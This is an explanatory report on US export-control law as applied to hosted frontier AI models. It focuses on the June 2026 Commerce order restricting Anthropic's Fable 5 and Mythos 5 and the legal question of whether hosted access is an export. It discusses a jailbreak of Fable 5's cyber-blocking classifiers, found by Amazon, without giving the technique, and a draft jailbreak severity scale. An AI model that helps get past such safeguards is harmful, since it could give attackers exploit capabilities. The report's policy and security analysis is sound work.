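# When governments restrict foreign access to frontier AI models, and what it means for international companies

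## What is controlled when a state limits access to an AI model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers sell access to these models worldwide, and a government that fears what some customers might do can order a developer to stop serving them. The United States first did this in June 2026, when its Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two new models. The department relied on export control law, which requires sellers to get government permission before providing certain goods, software or know-how to foreigners.

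The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs American export controls on civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. It gets its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and exercises them through detailed rules called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Those rules work best for things that cross a border, whether as physical goods or as files. A model that answers questions over the internet stays where it is, and each answer involves several different things.

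### Weights, access, outputs and chips

Suppose someone in Paris types a question to a model in a Virginia data center. The text crosses the Atlantic, specialized chips run it through the model, and an answer comes back. A state that wants to interfere could try to control the model's weights, the user's access, the answers or the chips.

The weights are the numbers that the model learned in training. Anyone who has them, the model's architecture, and enough computing power can run a copy. In the example, the weights are stored on the servers in Virginia, which the developer either owns or rents from a cloud company. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that a control on weights alone would not affect ordinary users of a hosted model, because the weights never leave the provider's servers. It would affect the developer's foreign employees and anyone abroad to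 whom the developer wanted to send a copy. The control must be in place before the weights are shared, because copies on other people's computers cannot be recalled. It is therefore too late to restrict access to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download.

BIS has tried to control model weights themselves only once. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations to the control list (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). BIS never enforced the rule, announced its end in May 2025 and formally rescinded it in November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, confirms that the rescission also removed the list entry for weights.

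Hosted access is the use of a model over the internet while its weights stay on the provider's servers. The user in Paris has an account, and the provider decides whether to answer each query. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the user sends a prompt and receives a reply but never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. Lawyers disagree about whether this is an export. In practice, it is the easiest of the four things to take away, because the provider can end it at any moment.

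The outputs are the model's answers. The chips in Virginia produce them, and the user in Paris receives a copy to keep or share. Most answers are of no interest to any government, but a few might be working instructions for a cyberattack. The EAR define "technology" as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item (and for a few related activities), and Rozenshtein thinks this definition arguably covers some of what a model writes. A state that controlled only outputs would depend on the provider's filters to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

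The chips that run a model often belong to a cloud company rather than the model's developer. Amazon, for example, supplies computing power to Anthropic. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has far more experience controlling chips than models. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a public rule issued that October, restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and BIS has since extended the controls several times. The latest extension, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), deals with chips that customers use remotely. It requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule is aimed at Chinese firms that rent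 foreign hardware to train or run their own models. It does not apply when someone in Paris uses an American company's model running in Virginia, because the chips stay in the United States.

### Territory and nationality

States usually justify their authority on the basis of territory or nationality. A state may regulate whatever lies or happens within its borders, and it may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are.

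American export control uses both location and nationality. *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), lists the items the rules cover, starting with all items in the United States, including goods only passing through. BIS also uses nationality when it forbids "U.S. persons" to support certain foreign weapons programs. Its definition of the term includes citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under American law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States.

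The rules also apply to US-origin items wherever they are, so sending a copy of American weights from a server in Paris to some other countries would still require American permission. Foreign-made goods are covered too if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of their value. The threshold is 25 percent for most destinations and 10 percent for a handful under the tightest embargoes, while for some sensitive items any controlled American content is enough. The rules also cover certain foreign products made directly with American technology. This extends the territorial principle well beyond US borders, so a foreign company that has never dealt with BIS may still have to apply to it for a license.

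The United States hardly needs to stretch its jurisdiction to control access to a hosted model. The provider is an American company with servers in the United States, so the government has authority over it through both nationality and territory, and needs none over the customer. Nationality can also determine which customers the provider must turn away. If the model runs in Virginia, a rule based on location would exclude both a French citizen and an American in Paris, while a rule based on nationality would exclude the French citizen in Paris and a French engineer in Virginia on a work visa. A provider can estimate a customer's location from an internet address but has no comparable way to tell their nationality, which is how an order about foreign nationals could lead Anthropic to switch off its models for everybody.

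### From item to license

BIS's rules work as a sequence, and a company can drop out of it at any stage.

A company first has to establish whether the item, meaning goods, software or technology, is "subject to the EAR", that is, within BIS's authority. If it is, the company has to check the rest of the rules to find out whether it needs a license. Published information and software are not subject to the EAR, and neither are the results of fundamental research. The weights of an unpublished American model probably are subject to it. Rozenshtein treats weights as the clearest case of a technology item, and the Harvard Law Review essay calls access to them "probably" a release of technology.

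The rules also require something to happen to the item, and they distinguish several such events. The examples here use a file of model weights and assume that weights are technology.

| Term | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | The item leaves the United States, physically or electronically | A developer in Virginia sends the file to its Paris office |
| Reexport | The item goes from one foreign country to another | The Paris office sends the file on to Singapore |
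| In-country transfer | The end use or the end user changes within one foreign country | The Paris office gives the file to another French company |
| Deemed export | Someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | The developer opens the file to a French engineer in Virginia |
| Deemed reexport | Someone releases technology or source code abroad to a national of another foreign country | The Paris office opens the file to a Brazilian colleague |

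An in-country transfer can take place without anything moving. BIS applied this in its November 2026 rule on chips. If a foreign data center already has the chips and later starts supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, that change of use itself requires a license. Conversely, a company can store technology or software abroad without this counting as an export, as long as it encrypts the material end to end to a set standard and does not deliberately keep it in an arms-embargoed country.

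The deemed export is the least intuitive of these events and the most important for AI companies, because they employ many foreigners. BIS treats a release to a foreign person as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so a release to an engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen is an export to Canada. A release occurs only when the foreign person learns the technology or source code by inspecting something that reveals it, or receives it in speech or writing. Sharing object code, the version of a program that a computer executes and people can hardly read, does not count as a deemed export.

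An individual is a foreign person unless they are a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person under immigration law, mainly a refugee or someone with asylum. A French engineer with a green card is not a foreign person, but a colleague on a work visa is. This status does not depend on where someone lives, so an American who moves to Paris does not become a foreign person. Sending the weights to Paris would still be an ordinary export, because the file leaves the country.

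There must also be a reason to require a license, which can come from three sources. The first is the Commerce Control List, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes items by their technical properties and sets license requirements by destination. The second is the intended use. For example, BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* require a license even for an unlisted item if the exporter knows that it will help make chips at a factory in China that produces the most advanced kinds. "Knows" includes being aware of a high probability, and the requirement still applies to an exporter who avoids finding out. The third source is a letter from BIS to a particular company.

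The last step is deciding whether to grant the license. According to *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application and have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If they disagree, the case goes up through a series of committees and can reach the President. BIS must settle an application or refer it upward within 90 days, not counting time spent checking on the foreign recipient or negotiating conditions. Before refusing a license, BIS sends the applicant a notice explaining its reasons, as far as national security allows. The applicant then has 20 days to reply, and 45 days to appeal once the refusal is final. A license may come with conditions, and BIS may revoke it without notice.

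The outcome depends heavily on whether officials start by presuming approval or refusal. For the chip-related uses just mentioned, BIS generally presumes refusal if the customer is headquartered in China, and approval if the customer is headquartered in the United States or a close partner country and is not majority-owned by a Chinese company.

### The is-informed letter

An is-informed letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tells one company that it now needs a license for stated transactions, whereas an ordinary change to the control list is public and applies to every exporter. Several end-use rules give BIS this power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) identified it in the sections on nuclear, missile, chemical and biological uses, and the chip rule has its own version. Under the chip rule, BIS must find an unacceptable risk that the item will serve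 one of the uses the rule describes. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, may give the notice. The official may give it orally, with a written version to follow within two working days.

The letter immediately requires a license for sales that needed none the day before. Since an application can take three months or longer, the requirement is in effect a ban in the meantime, unless BIS hurries. BIS did hurry for Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. On August 26, 2022, the government told the company that it needed a license, effective immediately, for any further export of its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia, as WorldECR reported in *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022). By September 1, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit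 Exports* (2022), it had authorized the exports Nvidia needed to continue developing the H100 and had let the company fill orders through Hong Kong for another year. The public rule on advanced chips followed in October.

Such letters often precede public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). That pattern fits 2022 better than 2025. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had adapted to comply with the earlier controls. The company faced a $5.5 billion charge as a result (Fidelity, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*). By August, BIS had approved sales of the H20 on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds.

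In May 2025 BIS sent letters to three suppliers of chip-design software, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis, in *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025), considered this a new use of such letters, because BIS had traditionally named particular customers as the risk and now named all of China. Synopsys (2025) announced on July 2 that BIS had withdrawn its letter, effective immediately, and Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025) quoted Cadence saying the same. The Congressional Research Service notes that the withdrawal came after China had agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American firms, so the restriction had at least some bargaining value, whatever BIS thought of the military risk.

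While the letters were in force, Chinese engineers could keep using the design software already installed on their machines. Kirkland & Ellis noted that they lost only updates, patches and other services. A customer of a hosted model has nothing installed, so it loses the whole product as soon as the provider cuts off access.

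## What did the American order to Anthropic in June 2026 do?

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent an is-informed letter to Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models. The letter restricted foreigners' access to two of those models. Within hours, Americans had also lost access to both, and no customer anywhere could use either model for two weeks. Lutnick withdrew the last restrictions on June 30.

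### The release and the warning

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on Tuesday, June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anthropic therefore gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work, under a program called Project Glasswing. Fable 5, the public version, had smaller AI systems called classifiers that screened requests and blocked those that appeared to be for help with a cyberattack. Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too.

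A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behavior, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic had warned at launch that Fable 5 would probably not resist every attempt. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards in the preceding weeks, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

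The administration was already uneasy about who had access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces this concern to April, when Anthropic gave an earlier Mythos model to 12 American technology and financial firms and then to about 40 more software companies. Anthropic later proposed another 111 organizations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved the list. Then Anthropic told officials it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that these included a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China, and that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Other news reports identified the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any link to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the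 government asked. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

The immediate trigger seems to have been a warning from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak in Fable 5, and the company told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. This account comes from two people familiar with Amazon. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

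### Friday, June 12

An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* cites Politico as reporting that the whole effort took about 24 hours and involved Bessent, Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, among others. But a source at Anthropic said that officials called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time, described Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a national security threat, and gave the company 90 minutes to take them down. According to the source, nobody had mentioned such a threat before. Both accounts could be true if the earlier conversations were about fixing a flaw and only the later one was about a threat, but no public record shows whether that is what happened.

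Anthropic kept the models running past the deadline. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and both models were offline by about 10 p.m. The 90-minute deadline came from the phone call, but the letter took effect immediately.

Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license", which permits particular transactions, before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models. The requirement expressly included deemed exports and deemed reexports, and Bloomberg's copy of the letter said it applied "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). It would last until further notice, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for ignoring it. Anthropic's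 other models stayed available.

Anthropic summarized the order as a ban on access by "any foreign national". The order's wording is broader in that it covers "any destination worldwide", which would include an American in Paris if using a hosted model counts as an export, a point lawyers dispute. It is also narrower, because "foreign person" excludes permanent residents, so Anthropic's green-card holders could lawfully have kept working with both models in the United States.

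Lutnick cited two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, from ECRA, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The second, an EAR rule, lets BIS require a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick's requirement applied to every country, and Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds. British hospitals, which had been using Fable 5 according to the member of Parliament Al Carns, lost access to it.

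Journalists who saw the letter disagreed about whether it gave a reason. Reuters reported that officials feared the models would be diverted to foreign military intelligence, while Bloomberg reported that Lutnick had offered no basis for the restrictions. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Lutnick cited the military-intelligence rule but did not explain what a foreign intelligence service would do with the models, which accounts for the difference between the two reports.

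### Why Americans lost access too

The letter did not stop Anthropic from serving American citizens in the United States, but the company would have had to identify them among its users. Anthropic said that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and the order left it no time to build one.

The details a provider normally holds about a customer, such as an email address or a payment card, do not establish citizenship. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have stopped foreign students and visa holders in the United States, whom the letter also covered. Business accounts are even harder to check, because an American bank may connect thousands of employees to a model through a single account, and the provider cannot see which of them are foreign. Mistakes could bring criminal penalties, so Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

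The order also affected Anthropic's own workforce. Rozenshtein pointed out that a ban on foreign employees might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix whatever was worrying the government.

The worldwide shutdown was technically Anthropic's decision, but officials had demanded it at 1 p.m. that day. Export control law does not normally cover an American company's sales to Americans at home, so the administration had no obvious way to order a complete withdrawal under that law, but its ban on foreigners' access led to one anyway. An official told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that the model needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks, so the administration probably did not mind that Americans lost access too.

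### A grave flaw or a minor one

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's side on June 13. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak in the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware quotes Sacks as saying that officials then imposed the export control "reluctantly". A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

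In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. According to the company, the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that if regulators applied this standard to everyone, releases of new frontier models would essentially stop.

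By June 30, Anthropic had studied Amazon's report with Amazon and the government. It said Fable 5 had identified several vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. The June 12 statement does not mention that code. Anthropic then tested weaker models on the same problems. Its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

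Both sides agree that there was a jailbreak, that officials asked Anthropic to act on it, and that Anthropic left the model up because it thought the problem minor. They disagree about how much an attacker would have gained. Anthropic has the stronger case so far, because it named the models it had tested and reported the results, while the administration published nothing to support the talk of a cyber weapon. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. But she got the report from Anthropic, which was not a neutral judge of its own product. Anthropic's tests show that this jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new, but they cannot rule out that a more determined attempt would have got further.

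The administration also gave several different reasons for the order. Sacks wanted a jailbreak fixed, the official who spoke to Axios wanted time to strengthen government systems, and Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not say what evidence the government had. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access in its talks with the company (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). A week after the letter, President Trump said he did not consider Anthropic a security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly" (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat*, 2026).

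Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the fullest official explanation on record when he testified before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis itself, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts rated Fable 5's safeguards more highly than the order suggests, although they may have reached that view only after June 12. Kessler also confirmed that there had been no interagency review, which BIS does not need for an is-informed letter.

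### Two weeks of talks and a partial exemption

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met Commerce officials the next day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. According to Herrera and Nolan, the talks had stalled by Tuesday, partly because officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. Many security experts consider such guardrails impossible to build with current methods.

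Lutnick sent his second letter on Friday, June 26, two weeks after the first, to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, who had held many of the conversations with him. The letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a license to the organizations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees. It also let Anthropic's own foreign employees use the model. The annex listed more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

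The exemption did not cover Fable 5, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first while the heavily guarded public version stayed unavailable. That makes sense if the government cared mainly about who the users were, since it could vet a hundred institutions but not the general public. Oddly, a literal reading of the letter also allowed a foreign engineer at Anthropic to work on Mythos 5 but not on Fable 5, which is the same model with more safeguards.

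The most important change for multinational employers was the treatment of foreign staff. Under the first letter, each person's nationality decided whether Anthropic needed a license. Under the second, an Indian or French employee could use Mythos 5 because their employer was a listed company. The second letter did not help unlisted companies, however carefully they screened their staff.

| Letter | Models it changed | Whom Anthropic could serve without a license |
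|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Only people and organizations in the United States that were not foreign persons |
| June 26 | Mythos 5 | In addition, the listed institutions with their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees |
| June 30 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Everyone, unless Commerce reimposed the requirement |

### The lifting and its conditions

On June 30, Lutnick lifted the license requirement for both models. Anthropic still considered the flaw minor, but by then it had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also interrupted customers' ordinary programming work more often than before.

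The release was conditional. The law firm Spencer Fane reports that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", and that the specific terms of those commitments remain undisclosed. Anthropic published four promises on the same day, which may overlap with what it told Lutnick. It would give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards before release. It would quickly report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show officials its threat reports before publishing them. It would set aside staff and computing power for joint research. And it would work toward a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

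Anthropic was also drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion. No agreed scale existed on June 12, so the government and the company had no common way to decide whether the flaw justified taking a model away from its users.

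Fable 5 returned worldwide on Wednesday, July 1, on Anthropic's own services, with the big cloud platforms to follow. Some previous Mythos 5 users remained without access because the model was still limited to selected American organizations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners at home and abroad. Although the legal requirement had ended for both models, foreign partners in Project Glasswing still had to wait for Anthropic and Washington to reach an understanding.

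### What remains undisclosed

Bloomberg published the June 12 letter on June 16, but the two later letters are known mainly from what journalists and lawyers have quoted. Outsiders have not seen the commitments that Anthropic must keep to avoid another order. It is also unclear how the government concluded that the danger had passed. Lutnick wrote on June 26 that appropriate safeguards were in place for trusted partners, but Axios could not establish how Anthropic had addressed the original concerns.

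On June 18, four House members from both parties sent a letter asking what the factual basis for the military-intelligence risk was, who had carried out the technical evaluations, and whether the department had held other models to the same standard (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They also asked what criteria would govern lifting the restriction and who would decide. In August, senators still called the original concern "undisclosed" and pointed out that the department and Anthropic had settled the matter out of public view (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

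## Is letting a foreigner use a hosted model an export?

Letting a foreigner use a hosted model is probably not an export under the rules as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has written and explained them since 2009. In his June 12 letter, Lutnick assumed that it is. The letter's effect on ordinary customers depends on that assumption, because the two powers he cited apply only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. If answering a prompt is none of these, the department could at most have stopped Anthropic from giving the models' weights to foreigners, not from letting foreigners use the models.

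### The two powers behind the June letter

Lutnick relied partly on section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA. Section 4817 requires the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and to control them. In the text on FindLaw, the Commerce Secretary must set appropriate controls on any identified technology and may start with interim ones, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". An is-informed letter fits that description. A worldwide license requirement does not obviously go too far either. The Secretary must consider which countries already face restrictions, and who might use the technology and for what, and must at least require a license for countries under an arms embargo, but Congress set no upper limit.

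However, this power covers only technology that the government has already identified through a set process. The President leads the process, and the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State take part. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would slow its spread. They must also allow a public comment period. Yet Kessler told Congress that no interagency review took place. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, the House members asked on what basis the department claimed authority to bypass the process.

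Congress allowed a quick interim control on a technology that officials have already identified. The department's best argument would be that such a control is useless if it has to wait for public comments, but that doesn't justify skipping the identification. Unless officials had identified models like these beforehand, the letter seems to lack the foundation that section 4817 requires. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could act quickly but more openly by publishing the technical features of the models that worry it under 0Y521, a temporary category on its control list. Every developer would then know which models were covered.

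Section 4817(b)(4) also bars the Secretary from using section 4817 to control anything that Congress has exempted from economic sanctions. That exemption covers "informational materials", which arguably include Fable 5 and its answers, according to Harvard Law Review's essay. In the essay's account, the EAR have no such limit. That is true in general, but the limit does apply to section 4817, one of the two powers that Lutnick cited.

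Section 744.22(b) of the EAR requires no interagency process, but it is much narrower. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a company that it needs a license for "specific exports" because of an unacceptable risk that they will serve military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a few countries under tighter embargoes, such as Iran and North Korea. BIS defines military intelligence users as intelligence or reconnaissance organizations of the armed forces, and a separate rule covers other government intelligence agencies. BIS can also act on the intended use, but only if it involves weapons or other military items, such as building or repairing them.

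BIS may act against these organizations "wherever located", which gives the administration its best argument for a worldwide requirement. A Russian military intelligence officer could open an account from Paris under a false name, and Anthropic would probably not notice. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave BIS some factual basis for seeing such a risk. But the same argument would justify a worldwide license requirement for almost any sensitive product sold online. BIS also reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial, which would have applied to a British hospital asking to keep using Fable 5 just as it would to a Chinese intelligence bureau.

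Section 4817 could therefore support a worldwide requirement if the government had followed the process. Section 744.22 could support an immediate requirement if BIS had confined it to exports with a real link to the named countries' military intelligence. Citing both sections does not obviously make up for skipping the process under the first or exceeding the scope of the second.

The administration's general aim fits the statute. In the U.S. Code (2020), one purpose of export control is to keep items from people who would use them to disrupt critical infrastructure, and a model that finds and exploits software flaws could help them do so. The same policy statement commits the government to using export controls "only to the extent necessary" and after fully considering the economic impact. But a policy statement does not change what counts as an export.

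### What counts as an export

Apart from a special rule for spacecraft, section 734.13 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's EAR defines an export as either "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States" of an item, or the release or other transfer of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Services do not count as items.

The statute leaves the government slightly more room, because it defines "export" to *include* these two kinds of event, and BIS could perhaps add a third. But BIS's own rule uses "means" instead of "includes", which limits the term to those two. Until BIS amends the rule, the department has to show that a foreigner who uses a hosted model receives an item from the United States, or receives technology or source code while in the country.

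### What BIS told cloud companies

Cloud companies faced this problem years before anyone sold access to a language model. BIS addressed it in three advisory opinions, which are letters applying the rules to facts a company describes.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that a service renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), because the provider was not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Sending the customer a manual that was not publicly available could be an export. Because supplying the computing power was not, the provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. In 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models because it could not determine its customers' nationality.

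In 2009, BIS also warned that American companies may not knowingly help with certain missile, chemical and biological weapons work, even by providing a service that involves no export. BIS has since extended these limits to certain activities that support foreign military intelligence, so it can stop an American company from serving Russian military intelligence without calling the service an export. The 2009 opinion made the restriction depend on what the provider knows about the customer's activities, so it would be hard to apply to every foreigner.

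In a January 2011 opinion, BIS confirmed that a foreign employee who maintains a cloud company's servers does not thereby receive a deemed export of the customer data stored on them, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*. Access to other controlled technology could still require a license. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) took the opinion to mean that the cloud customer, rather than the provider, is generally responsible for complying with export rules.

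The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came closest to addressing hosted models in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). A company had asked about foreign customers who ran programs on American servers without downloading them. BIS replied that the user sends in data and gets processed data back, so "there is no export of software". It applied this reasoning even to foreign government users of certain encryption programs, and found no basis for requiring a license. But it added that there "may be export of technology in this context", without saying when.

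These opinions do not have the force of the rules themselves. Latham & Watkins points out in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) that they depend on their facts and that BIS never meant them to cover every kind of cloud computing. BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations. But companies have relied on all three opinions for years, and Mayer Brown found them still posted on BIS's website at the end of June 2026, more than two weeks after Lutnick's letter.

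A hosted model works much like the software in the 2014 opinion. The customer sends text to an American server, which processes it and sends text back. The main difference is that most cloud software works on information the customer already has, whereas a model's output can include information that is new to the customer. Any convincing argument that hosted access is an export has to rely on that difference.

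### The weights as technology

One theory is that the model's weights are the controlled technology. Technology includes information necessary to use an item, and nobody can run a model without its weights. BIS also listed weights as a technology on its control list in January 2025, although it never enforced that entry. If the theory is right, giving a foreign employee a copy of the weights is an export, wherever the employee works.

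The best objection is that weights may be software rather than technology. A weights file looks rather like object code, because it consists of billions of numbers that a computer processes and a person can hardly interpret. BIS excludes object code from deemed exports, so if weights counted as object code, a foreign engineer in California could handle the file without a license. Sending it to Paris would still be an export, because the exclusion covers only transfers inside the United States. But the comparison is imperfect, because weights come out of training and have no readable original, whereas object code is translated from source code that programmers wrote. Technology seems the better label, and both Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay lean toward it, but BIS currently has no rule that settles the question.

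Lutnick's letter named the two models themselves, not only their weights, as things Anthropic could not export. Mayer Brown believes this was the first time the Commerce Department had treated a model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The firm also points out that technology has to be necessary for some item, and that the letter did not identify one. The vagueness matters because "model" can mean either a file that somebody can copy or a service that answers questions, and customers of the service never receive the file.

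### The answers as technology

The outputs theory avoids this problem, because an answer does reach the customer. If a model writes working instructions for breaking into a power company's network, and those instructions are necessary for using attack software that BIS controls, the answer is arguably technology. Sending it to Toronto is a transmission out of the United States, and showing it to a foreign student in Boston is a release. BIS left room for cases like this in 2014, when it wrote that cloud software might involve an export of technology.

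BIS wrote in 2009 that when a customer takes the results of a computation out of the country, the company that supplied the computing power is generally not the exporter. A provider might cite this opinion to argue that the customer is the exporter, but the opinion is unlikely to protect a developer that knowingly lets its model send out controlled information. The provider in the 2009 case could not see what its customers were running, whereas Anthropic's own model writes the answers and its classifiers screen requests for signs of a cyberattack.

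The theory's more serious weakness is its scope. Most answers contain nothing that BIS controls, and much of what a model writes is already public, which puts it outside the EAR. As Rozenshtein argues, the government could justify a ban on all foreign access only as a precaution, on the grounds that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. Anthropic and the administration disagreed about whether the filters could do that. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that Lutnick did not mention individual outputs or identify the controlled items they would help with. It also expresses doubt that an answer the model has not yet written can count as released.

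Of the three theories, this is the government's strongest against a provider that serves ordinary customers. It fits how the dispute ended, since Lutnick lifted the requirement after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. Mayer Brown also thinks BIS may have been concerned about what these models could produce for attackers, rather than claiming authority over AI models in general. But on this theory the remedy is better filtering or a license requirement for certain kinds of answers, because BIS could not control ordinary ones, such as a contract summary for a French lawyer.

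### Access as a release

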